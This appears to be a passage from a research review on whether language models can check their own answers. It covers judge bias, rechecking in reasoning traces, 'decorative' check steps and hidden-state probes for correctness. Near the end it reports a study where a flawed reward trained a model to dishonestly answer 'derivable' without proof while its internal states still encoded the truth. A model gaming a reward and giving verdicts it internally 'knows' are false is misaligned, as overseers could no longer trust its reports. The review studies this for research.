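Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels had a small but consistent effect on how ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own sets after the analysis controlled for quality and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. With labels, sets marked as the judge's own scored about 4.9 and those marked as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of who had actually chosen them. Hiding authorship removes this bias.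 Because story ingredients have no right answer, the experiment does not show how many wrong answers the bias would lead a judge to accept.

GPT-5's near-perfect score in a fresh prompt is unusual and probably means most of the broken fixes were easy to recognise. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used a harder test, in which the wrong answers were short Python programs that had passed an incomplete set of unit tests. MiMo-v2.5-Pro, a recent reasoning model, scored only 0.64 at separating its own faulty programs from its correct ones. It scored 0.79 on programs from a much smaller model, but those were different programs, so the gap may have nothing to do with which model wrote them. Errors that have survived one check are harder to catch with another, and the errors left in a reasoning model's answers may be of this kind.

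Song had Claude Opus 4.6 review its own work in the original conversation and in a new one, and found no clear difference. The work consisted of 30 pieces of code and writing, to which Song had added 150 errors. The score, which combined the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. But the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two different models.

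This study deserves less weight than the others. It is small, the records for Opus omit its raw output, and Song discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them. The errors were also introduced on purpose, so the study does not test whether a model can find its own mistakes.

### Puzzles, mathematics and facts

The benefit of verification also depended on the task. In the study by Lu and colleagues, Sudoku, 3SAT and the two sets of mathematics problems gave larger gains than the other five benchmarks, whichever models were involved, although the gains from self-verification were small everywhere. Lu and colleagues point out that Sudoku and 3SAT are hard to solve and easy to check in the sense of complexity theory. But their 3SAT problems had at most eight variables, so a program could solve them instantly by trying every possible solution,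 of which there were at most 256. A simpler reason is that a completed Sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it, so the judge only has to look for repeated digits.

Matrix multiplication gave smaller gains. Lu and colleagues say that there is no shortcut for checking a product. Freivalds' algorithm is a fast randomised check, but it saves little work on matrices this small. In science, social science and everyday knowledge, the judge needs the same facts as the solver.

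The gains in competition mathematics need a different explanation, since the judge usually has to solve the problem again. Solving it again can still reveal a calculation error, but rarely a false fact the model has learned.

Facts can still be easier to recognise than to recall. After their experiments on invented facts, Davidson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise obscure facts. They could recognise but not recall somewhat better-known facts, and they could do both for the best-known ones. GPT-5.4, set to reason briefly, recalled 50% of basketball scores from around 2013. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

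That is a false acceptance rate of only 12%, but the researchers had invented the incorrect scores. A model would probably accept more of its own wrong answers, because they were plausible enough for it to produce. In a similar test with music charts, the models rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later.

Higher reasoning effort changed overall accuracy very little, but it made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept both true and false statements. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 often declined to recall obscure facts but was less cautious when asked to judge them.

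### Checking answers about images

Reinforcement learning does not seem to have made small vision-language models good judges of their own answers. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five such models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on geometry and other visual mathematics problems. Each model wrote four or eight answers to a question and then chose the best. Taking the model's most common answer was more accurate than letting it choose in 19 of 20 comparisons.

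On the geometry problems, the best of the five models, VL-Rethinker-7B, scored 60.1% with one answer. With eight answers, it scored 62.1% by majority vote and 58.9% when it chose among them itself. A smaller model, VLAA-Thinker-3B, fell from 44.2% to 23.5% when it chose among eight answers. Some of that drop occurred because the VLAA models tended to solve the problem again instead of choosing an answer as instructed. The prompt also required every model to name its choice before giving any reasons. A prompt like that can make a verifier much worse, as GPT-4's results on the Game of 24 show.

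Wu and colleagues also hid the image from the judge. They report that this improved its choices, but in their full results it helped in ten comparisons, hurt in nine and made no difference in one. The judges apparently made little use of the image, even though many of the questions depend on it.

In *Verification Mirage*, models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers about medical images. The researchers reduced this to 39.5% by using a more specific check instead of asking for a general verdict. The model first answers the question again without access to its original answer. It writes a neutral question about what in the image would distinguish the two answers, such as which side of the body a finding is on. A fresh copy of the model answers only that question from the image. A final step matches this observation to one of the two answers, with no indication of which came first.

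The new procedure also rejected about 38% of right answers, roughly twice as many as before. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, rose only from about 55.5% to 61.2%, with chance at 50%. In a five-round revision loop, ordinary self-verification lowered the models' average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. The more specific check prevented this decline but barely improved accuracy, which ended at 41.3%.

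## What rechecking inside a reasoning trace changes

A judge in a fresh prompt sees an answer only after the solver has finished. Reasoning models also recheck their work while they are still solving. The best-known example comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model using only reinforcement learning. In January 2025, the company published a passage from one of the model's traces and called it an "aha moment".

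### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* includes a trace in which a model was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squared both sides, rearranged, and squared again to get a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then said it would re-evaluate its work step by step, and squared the original equation once more. The paper presents this passage as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops advanced problem-solving strategies without being taught them.

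The published working is correct as far as the fourth-degree equation, and the new attempt starts with the same step as the old one. The example omits the lines just before the interruption and ends before the answer, so it shows that the model started over, but not that it had found an error or that starting over helped.

DeepSeek also counted ten "reflective" words during training and found five to seven times as many by the end. The list includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument. Responses were also getting much longer, which would raise a raw count even if the model's habits hadn't changed. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. Because these changes came at about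 the same time, they don't show that rechecking made the model more accurate.

### After the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often rechecking changes an answer. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC (the qualifying contest for AIME), OlympiadBench and MATH-500.

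A separate language model read each trace line by line, together with the question, and listed every line that stated an answer or left only trivial arithmetic. For example, if the question asks for *m* + *n* where the answer has the form *m*√*n*, a line ending in 36√2 gives the candidate answer 38. A program, rather than the language model, then checked whether each candidate was correct. Everything after the first candidate counted as reflection, and each step from one candidate to the next fell into one of five types.

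| Earlier candidate | Next candidate | Effect of the reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirms a right answer |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirms a wrong answer |
| Wrong | Right | Corrects an error |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Replaces one error with another |
| Right | Wrong | Spoils a right answer |

Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected an error. On average across the benchmarks, reflection added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy, depending on the model, and used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens.

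The 90% figure makes rechecking look less useful than it may be. If a model's first answer is right nine times in ten, even a perfect checker would mostly confirm it. Models also restate their answers several times per trace, so one right answer can produce five confirmations, while an error needs correcting only once. A confirmation can also be informative, because an answer that has passed a sound check deserves more trust than an unchecked one.

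The share of wrong first answers that reflection corrected is a more useful measure. We can calculate a net version from the accuracies Kang and colleagues report for each benchmark, which subtracts the right answers that reflection spoiled. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a later version of R1.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-0528, first → final | Errors removed | Qwen3-8B, first → final | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
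| AIME 2024 | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC | 96.4% → 95.8% | none | 91.6% → 92.8% | 14% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.4% → 82.6% | 19% | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% |

On MATH-500, reflection cut DeepSeek-R1-0528's wrong answers from 24 out of 500 to 8, although this raised its accuracy by only 3.2 points. On AIME, almost all of the model's errors remained after reflection.

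The MATH-500 figures may be too generous. Four people checked 426 extracted candidate answers and judged 94% to be correctly extracted. The 6% error rate is higher than the share of DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answers that were wrong on MATH-500, so some apparent corrections may be lines that the extracting model mistook for answers. The reviewers looked only at candidates the extracting model had found, so they could not tell how many it had missed.

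Kang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B without reflection by training a small model to detect the first candidate answer and stopping the reasoning there. Responses became 29.9% shorter, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, which more than doubled the number of errors. Some of this loss may come from stopping too early, since the detector learned from the same kind of extracted labels.

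The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 6.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500, compared with 3.7 on AIME 2024. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. But reflection removed a larger share of errors on MATH-500 than on the other benchmarks, so at least some of the extra checking there was worthwhile.

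### Rechecking as training material

Models improve when they train on traces full of reflection, even though reflection changes few answers. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct traces with many candidate answers and cut them off at the first candidate, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They made six training sets of 28 million tokens each and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on them.

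With traces from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and reflection for only 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, reflection accounted for 1.15 of 3.8 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that rechecking often shows another way to solve the same problem, so a model trained on it becomes a better solver.

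A further experiment trained models on traces that all reached the right answer, but varied the share that included a corrected error from none to all. The share made no consistent difference, and the trained models followed a wrong candidate with a right one only 4% to 6% of the time. Kambhampati's group had argued that a model needs "corrections data" to learn useful criticism, but in this experiment training on thousands of corrections did not make the models better at fixing their errors.

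Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy mainly by making more first answers correct. In two open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the accuracy added by reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Because fewer first answers were wrong after training, reflection must have removed a slightly larger share of the remaining errors. Both models had already learned from long reasoning traces, so the comparison does not show how rechecking first develops.

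### Changes of strategy during training

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a trace, including before the first answer. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and saved copies of each model along the way. From these copies they collected over a million traces on competition mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. GPT-4o then labelled the traces that contained a "shift", which required both an explicit cue such as "wait" and an actual change of approach.

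About 6.3% of traces contained a shift, far below the rates at which Lu and colleagues found rechecking phrases, partly because a phrase alone did not count as a shift. The smallest model answered correctly in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of traces without one. That comparison is misleading because more than 80% of the model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift, so the mathematics results are more informative.

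| Model | Accuracy before and after training | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.0% → 35.0% | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6% → 66.4% | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% → 48.4% | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Part of the gap arises because models change strategy more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap for the smallest model shrank from 18 points to 8. This comparison still does not show that changing strategy does harm, since a model may do so because its attempt is already failing.

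The main limitation is that the models were small and learned little. They trained for at most 1,000 steps and gained 4 to 8 points in mathematics, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and gained 62 points on AIME 2024. If useful rechecking develops only in large models after long training, this study could not have found it. The prompts also included an invitation to reconsider, and the crossword prompt supplied a sentence for doing so, so many of the shifts may not have been spontaneous.

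The researchers did test DeepSeek-R1 itself, and it too was less accurate in traces with a shift. But even without a shift it was right only 54.3% of the time on MATH-500, while *DeepSeek-R1* reports 97.3% for the same model and benchmark. The test setup probably kept the model from working normally or marked many of its right answers as wrong.

### Reconsidering on request

After each answer from the smallest model, the researchers added a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider" and had the model answer again. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6% across all traces. The gain was larger on the traces with the highest entropy, in which the model had been least certain which token to write next. On the crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

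When rechecking, the model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because two thirds of the answers were wrong to begin with, so this improvement does not show that the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. By the formula for repeated rechecking, those rates would move accuracy towards about 50%.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, on 15,200 traces. The models were poor at noticing their own errors as they wrote, but they turned away from wrong paths when researchers inserted expressions of uncertainty. Even when the error's location was known, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. These were not reasoning models, so the balance between noticing and repairing errors may be different after RLVR.

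### Errors caught before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' method cannot detect an error that a model fixes before it writes its first candidate answer, because it counts the corrected answer as a correct first try. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 9,232 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,450 after it. Much of the useful checking could happen in the earlier part of the trace.

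Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, labelled backtracking throughout 6,000 AIME traces from Qwen3-8B, including the part before the first answer. An isolated backtrack early in the trace was often compatible with a right answer. Traces with wrong answers more often had serious backtracks that recurred and clustered near the end. An average over all changes of direction, like the one for shifts, mixes these two patterns. The late clusters may simply mean that the problem was too hard for the model.

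Revision can also be associated with higher accuracy. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of written text, and tracked which multiple-choice option it favoured at each step. In 32% of cases the model settled on one option and later switched to another, and its accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. About half of the switches ended on the right answer. The correlation between revision and accuracy seems to depend on the model and the task, so it cannot establish whether rechecking works.

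Inserting an error gives a cleaner test, because the researchers know where the error is and that the model has to deal with it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) placed a false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's trace and let the model continue. Qwen3-4B recovered within the trace in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500.

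By contrast, three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs recovered within the trace less than 6% of the time on GSM8K, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer after a trace that had ended with a wrong one. Phan and colleagues used newly written questions to test whether the models had memorised the answers, and hid the original question to test whether they had ignored the trace and solved the problem afresh. The effect persisted in both tests. If models can repair an error without writing anything about it, counting written corrections misses some repairs.

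The models did much worse on their own errors. When an unaltered trace on GSM8K ended with a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right only 5% to 11% of the time. (The paper reports at most 1.9% because it divides by all answers, not just those that followed a wrong trace.) The models had already failed to correct these errors during the trace, whereas a model that can do algebra would rarely write an inserted slip like 3 + 4 = 6 itself. Recovery from inserted slips therefore probably overstates how well a model catches its own mistakes.

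*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested a more serious kind of error by giving models an incorrect first step, formatted as if they had written it themselves. Most of the open reasoning models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points of accuracy, and Qwen3-235B-A22B lost none. A model that always followed the bad step to its conclusion would have lost far more, so this is good evidence that reasoning models can abandon a wrong start. Comparing only their first and final answers misses this part of checking.

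### Steps that do not affect the answer

A written check may have no influence on the answer at all. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call such steps "decorative" and measure them by changing the numbers in a step. They cut the trace off right after the step, make the model answer immediately, and record how much the change affects the probability of the answer that the full trace leads to. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed as well. If the two differences in probability are Δ<sub>intact</sub> and Δ<sub>changed</sub>, the score of a step *s* is

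$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\big)$$

A step counts as decorative if its True-Thinking Score (TTS) is 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. Removing the lower-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps preserved most of its accuracy, so the score identifies steps the model can do without.

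In one example, a smaller Nemotron model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checked the result. When the researchers made the check false by changing its numbers, the model's confidence in cot *x* changed by less than one part in a hundred billion. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the check was only for show. But a good solver should ignore a false check of a correct result, and a check that finds no error should not change the answer. The score also measures only how a step affects the answer the model would give immediately, so a remark such as "let me try another way" could redirect everything that follows and still score close to zero.

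More worryingly, models sometimes gave the wrong answer even when a correct check followed errors in the earlier steps. The researchers selected these cases for a further experiment, so the cases do not show how often models ignore a correct check.

Some rechecking seems unnecessary. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to give a lower probability to the first word of a reflection when the reflection only affirmed earlier work. They therefore blocked the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability. This shortened traces by 8.4% to 18.7% across five models, with almost no change in accuracy. The result applies only to checks that would have started with a low-probability "wait", because the models could still start checks with a high-probability "wait" or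 with other words.

### Final-answer rewards and the use of reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether RLVR makes a model depend more on what it writes. They cut each trace off after every token *k* and measured *p<sub>k</sub>*, the probability that the model would then give its eventual answer. With *T* tokens in the full trace, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

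$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If a model is 90% sure of its answer before it writes any reasoning and 92% sure at the end, CIR is close to zero. If the model becomes confident only in the last few lines, CIR is high.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Accuracy could still improve, because the model had learned to do some of the tasks without reasoning. To confirm this, they trained the model again without letting it reason before answering. On tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, this version was about as accurate as the one trained with reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning scored well on either measure, the model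 trained with reasoning was 18 points more accurate.

These results come mainly from a small model and from tasks such as rotating a matrix, which a network may be able to do without writing out the steps. Such tasks are not typical of problems that take a reasoning model thousands of tokens. CIR also falls when a model rechecks its answer. Once the model has reached that answer, *p<sub>k</sub>* is already close to *p<sub>T</sub>*, so every further token of confirmation lowers the average, even if the model needed all of its earlier reasoning. A low CIR could therefore come from a model that ignores its reasoning or from one that finishes early and then checks.

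Two changes to training raised the low CIR scores. For eight of the weakest tasks, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations per task from a stronger model before RLVR. CIR then reached about 0.4 during RLVR, whereas without this step it fell to about 0.05. Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR without lowering accuracy. The model could learn to rely on its written reasoning, but rewarding only the final answer often did not train it to do so.

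## Signals of correctness inside the network

A model's written checks are an incomplete record of its checking. Some models repaired an inserted error without writing anything about it, and others wrote checks that had no effect on the answer. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of correctness in the numbers a network computes as it writes. For each token, every layer produces a list of these numbers, typically a few thousand, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts something about the text, such as whether the answer the model has just written is correct. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

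$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *h* is the hidden state and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights *w* and *b* to examples with known labels and leave the model itself unchanged.

### Predicting whether an intermediate answer is right

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) trained probes on six open reasoning models. Five were Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and only the sixth, QwQ-32B, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. The problems came from GSM8K, AIME, MATH (the source of MATH-500) and KnowLogic, which contains multiple-choice logic questions. The researchers split each trace wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check" marked a new line of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the answer in each piece and compared it with the answer key. The probe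 received only the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece.

The probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an AUROC (the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one) of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 104 answers to 25 problems.

The probes were also well calibrated: about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be right were right. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was at most 0.10 in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and at most 0.14 in the others. But a well-calibrated probe can be a poor verifier. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B had a gap of only 0.03, yet its reported scores imply that it accepted about 95% of wrong answers. Most of the answers were right, so a probe that gave every answer the same high probability would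 also have been well calibrated. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on MATH, the scores imply that the probe accepted about 20% of wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each probe on datasets other than the one it was trained on. These are some of the AUROC scores:

| Trained on | Tested on | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | MATH | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| MATH | GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.55 |
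| MATH | AIME | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MATH | KnowLogic | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| KnowLogic | MATH | 0.74 | 0.81 |

One paper concludes that its correctness probes transfer between mathematical datasets but not reliably between mathematics and logic. In QwQ-32B, however, the probe trained on MATH was close to guessing on GSM8K, whose problems are easier. Calibration also transferred badly. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers on AIME, the probabilities from probes trained on other datasets were off by 25 to 31 percentage points on average.

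A probe for correctness did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no long-reasoning training, than on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning to write long traces strengthened the signal of correctness. But the comparison was uneven, because the probe had at most 1,000 training examples from the ordinary model and 6,259 from the reasoning model. The reasoning model was also trained on worked traces rather than through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the result is little evidence about that method.

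Zhang and colleagues used a probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B as soon as an intermediate answer scored high enough. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens on MATH and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Much of the confirmatory rechecking was therefore unnecessary, and they conclude that the models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use that information. But the probe had an advantage over the model because it had learned from an answer key which hidden states go with right answers. Rewarding only the final answer also gives a model no reason to stop early.

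### What else a probe may detect

A probe's success shows that someone with labelled examples can extract information from the hidden states, but the model may not use that information, and it may not even concern the particular answer. A probe that only recognised hard problems would still predict correctness better than chance. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which a probe predicted success on trivia questions before the model had written any of its answer.

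*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this explanation on a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe predicted success on logic questions with an AUROC of 0.758 from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Token confidence alone reached only 0.515. On 1,164 further questions, however, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe.

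Question difficulty did not fully explain the probe's results. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, across 73 pairs. But a language model fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the visible text also contained much of the information.

In larger reasoning models, the text was nearly as informative as the hidden states. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, gave hard mathematics problems to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of rechecking sentences, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Both differences were smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance as evidence that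 a probe was using information from the hidden states.

Subhnil and colleagues also examined which errors the probe missed. They restarted each failed trace from many points, usually 8 or 16 times per point, to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe accepted 47% of the wrong answers when the model could still have succeeded from any of these points. It accepted 81% when a single step had made recovery very unlikely. On problems the model almost never solved from the start, the rate was within two percentage points of 81%.

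The probe was therefore worst at detecting the errors that the model would probably repeat. The hidden states may still contain some of the information it missed. A second probe, trained on the success rates of the restarted traces, tended to score traces ruined by a single step lower than recoverable ones, whereas the first probe did the opposite.

### How one model checks a Countdown answer

To find out what a network does when it checks an answer, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Countdown with the recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After training, the model always laid out its work in the same way, labelling each attempt either "this works" or "not" followed by the target. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it made five attempts:

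| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | rejected |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | rejected |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | rejected |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | rejected |
| 40 × 14 ÷ 20 | 28 | accepted |

The verdict depends on whether the label begins with "this" or "not". Lee and colleagues traced the choice through two kinds of component:

1. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model had found a correct solution, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt.
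2. These heads activate weights in later layers, each of which pushes the hidden state in a fixed direction. The researchers translated the directions into the nearest words in the model's vocabulary. Some were close to "yes", "correctly" or "success", and others to "incorrect" or Chinese words for "failed" and "not enough". Together they make "this" or "not" more likely.

Removing the weights linked to success made "this" less likely, but it usually remained the most likely next word. Removing just three of the heads, all in the same layer, made the model reject almost every correct solution and keep searching. The test covered 300 problems that the model had originally solved, so it measured false rejections but not false acceptances. Removing other small sets of heads had the same effect, and Lee and colleagues describe the three as a critical component, not the full mechanism.

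The check only compares the number the model has written with the target and does not redo the arithmetic. In the first row of the table, the model gives 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6, but the error does no harm because neither number is the target, 28. In another problem, the model had to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. Its first attempt, 87 − 38 − 3, was correct, but it miscalculated the result as 113 and rejected it. Lee and colleagues could also force a false acceptance on this problem. When they pushed the hidden state in the probe's "solved" direction, the model accepted an expression it had just calculated as 52.

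Much of this mechanism existed before reinforcement learning. The original Qwen model could use the same format when given five worked examples, and disabling the 33 heads disrupted its checking in almost every case. Disabling the three heads had less effect, so training may have concentrated an existing ability in fewer components. A larger reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was harder to disrupt. Even with 351 of its 1,920 heads disabled, it usually rejected a correct solution at first but then corrected itself.

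### Checking against the prompt and against knowledge

Lee and colleagues distinguish between checking an answer against the prompt and checking it against general knowledge. Countdown needs only the first, because the prompt contains the target. A trivia question contains nothing that matches the right answer, and a competition problem states conditions but not the result, so the attention heads in the Countdown model would have no target to attend to. Lee and colleagues suspect that both kinds of checking lead to similar internal signals of success and failure, but they tested only checking against the prompt.

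*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied the second kind with Gemma 3 27B, which answered 7,227 trivia questions without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers showed the model its answers and asked whether they were correct, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones.

The hidden state at the line break just after the answer predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.986, or 0.958 among wrong answers alone. Gemma had in effect assessed the answer before reaching the request for a verdict. But this probe predicted Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was correct. When Gemma accepted a wrong answer, the internal signal usually indicated acceptance too, so most of these errors showed no sign of a more accurate internal judgment.

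Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the signal affected the verdict. They blanked out the answer in the prompt, which removed almost all of Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in one middle layer brought back about 74% of that ability. A probe could also predict the verdict from the hidden states at two later positions, but restoring those states had no effect. So information can be present at a point in the network without influencing the verdict from there.

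### Strengthening the signal

If a model's internal signal of correctness guides its reasoning, strengthening that signal might improve its answers. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a small model (3 million parameters) trained on a version of Countdown with explicit backtracking. By the end of a trace, probes predicted the final answer's correctness with an AUROC of about 0.94. But pushing the hidden states in the directions associated with correctness did not consistently improve the model's reasoning.

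Phan and colleagues had more success with a direction in the hidden states associated with criticism. To find it, they subtracted a model's average hidden state in ordinary correct runs from its hidden state in runs where it silently recovered from an inserted error. The words closest to the resulting direction included "wait", "nope" and "wrongly". Shifting the hidden states of four reasoning models in this direction improved their detection of errors in solutions to olympiad-level problems by about 5 percentage points. It also raised Qwen3-4B's recovery from inserted errors on GSM8K from 77% to nearly 90%.

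The benefit was much smaller on unaltered problems. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B improved from 94.3% to 95.0%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 93.0% to 92.8%. In some cases the models also rejected more correct solutions, so part of the effect was a greater tendency to reject solutions in general. Phan and colleagues suggest that errors on harder problems come from missing knowledge, which a more critical model would still lack.

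### Information missing from the verdict

Reinforcement learning can change a model's answer without erasing the information it needs to give a better one. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) deliberately used a flawed reward to train a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a goal followed from a set of facts and rules. The model earned a guaranteed reward for answering "derivable", even without a proof, but earned a reward for "underivable" only if it gave supporting work that a checker accepted. When the guaranteed reward was high enough, the model learned to answer "derivable" almost every time.

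A probe fitted before this training still separated derivable from underivable problems, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 across ten models that had stopped giving honest answers. Each underivable problem differed from a derivable one by a single term in one rule, so the probe could not have relied on length or the number of rules. However, its scores had shifted so far that, at the original cutoff, it labelled 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable. Using the probe as a verifier would require newly labelled examples to reset the cutoff.

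Ordinary RLVR does not deliberately reward false verdicts, so a gap this large may be unusual, but smaller gaps appeared without such a reward. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence depended mainly on whether its output looked plausible. Kumaran and colleagues found a weaker signal in the 856 cases where Gemma changed a wrong answer. A probe predicted which changes would produce the right answer with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.52 for Gemma's stated confidence.

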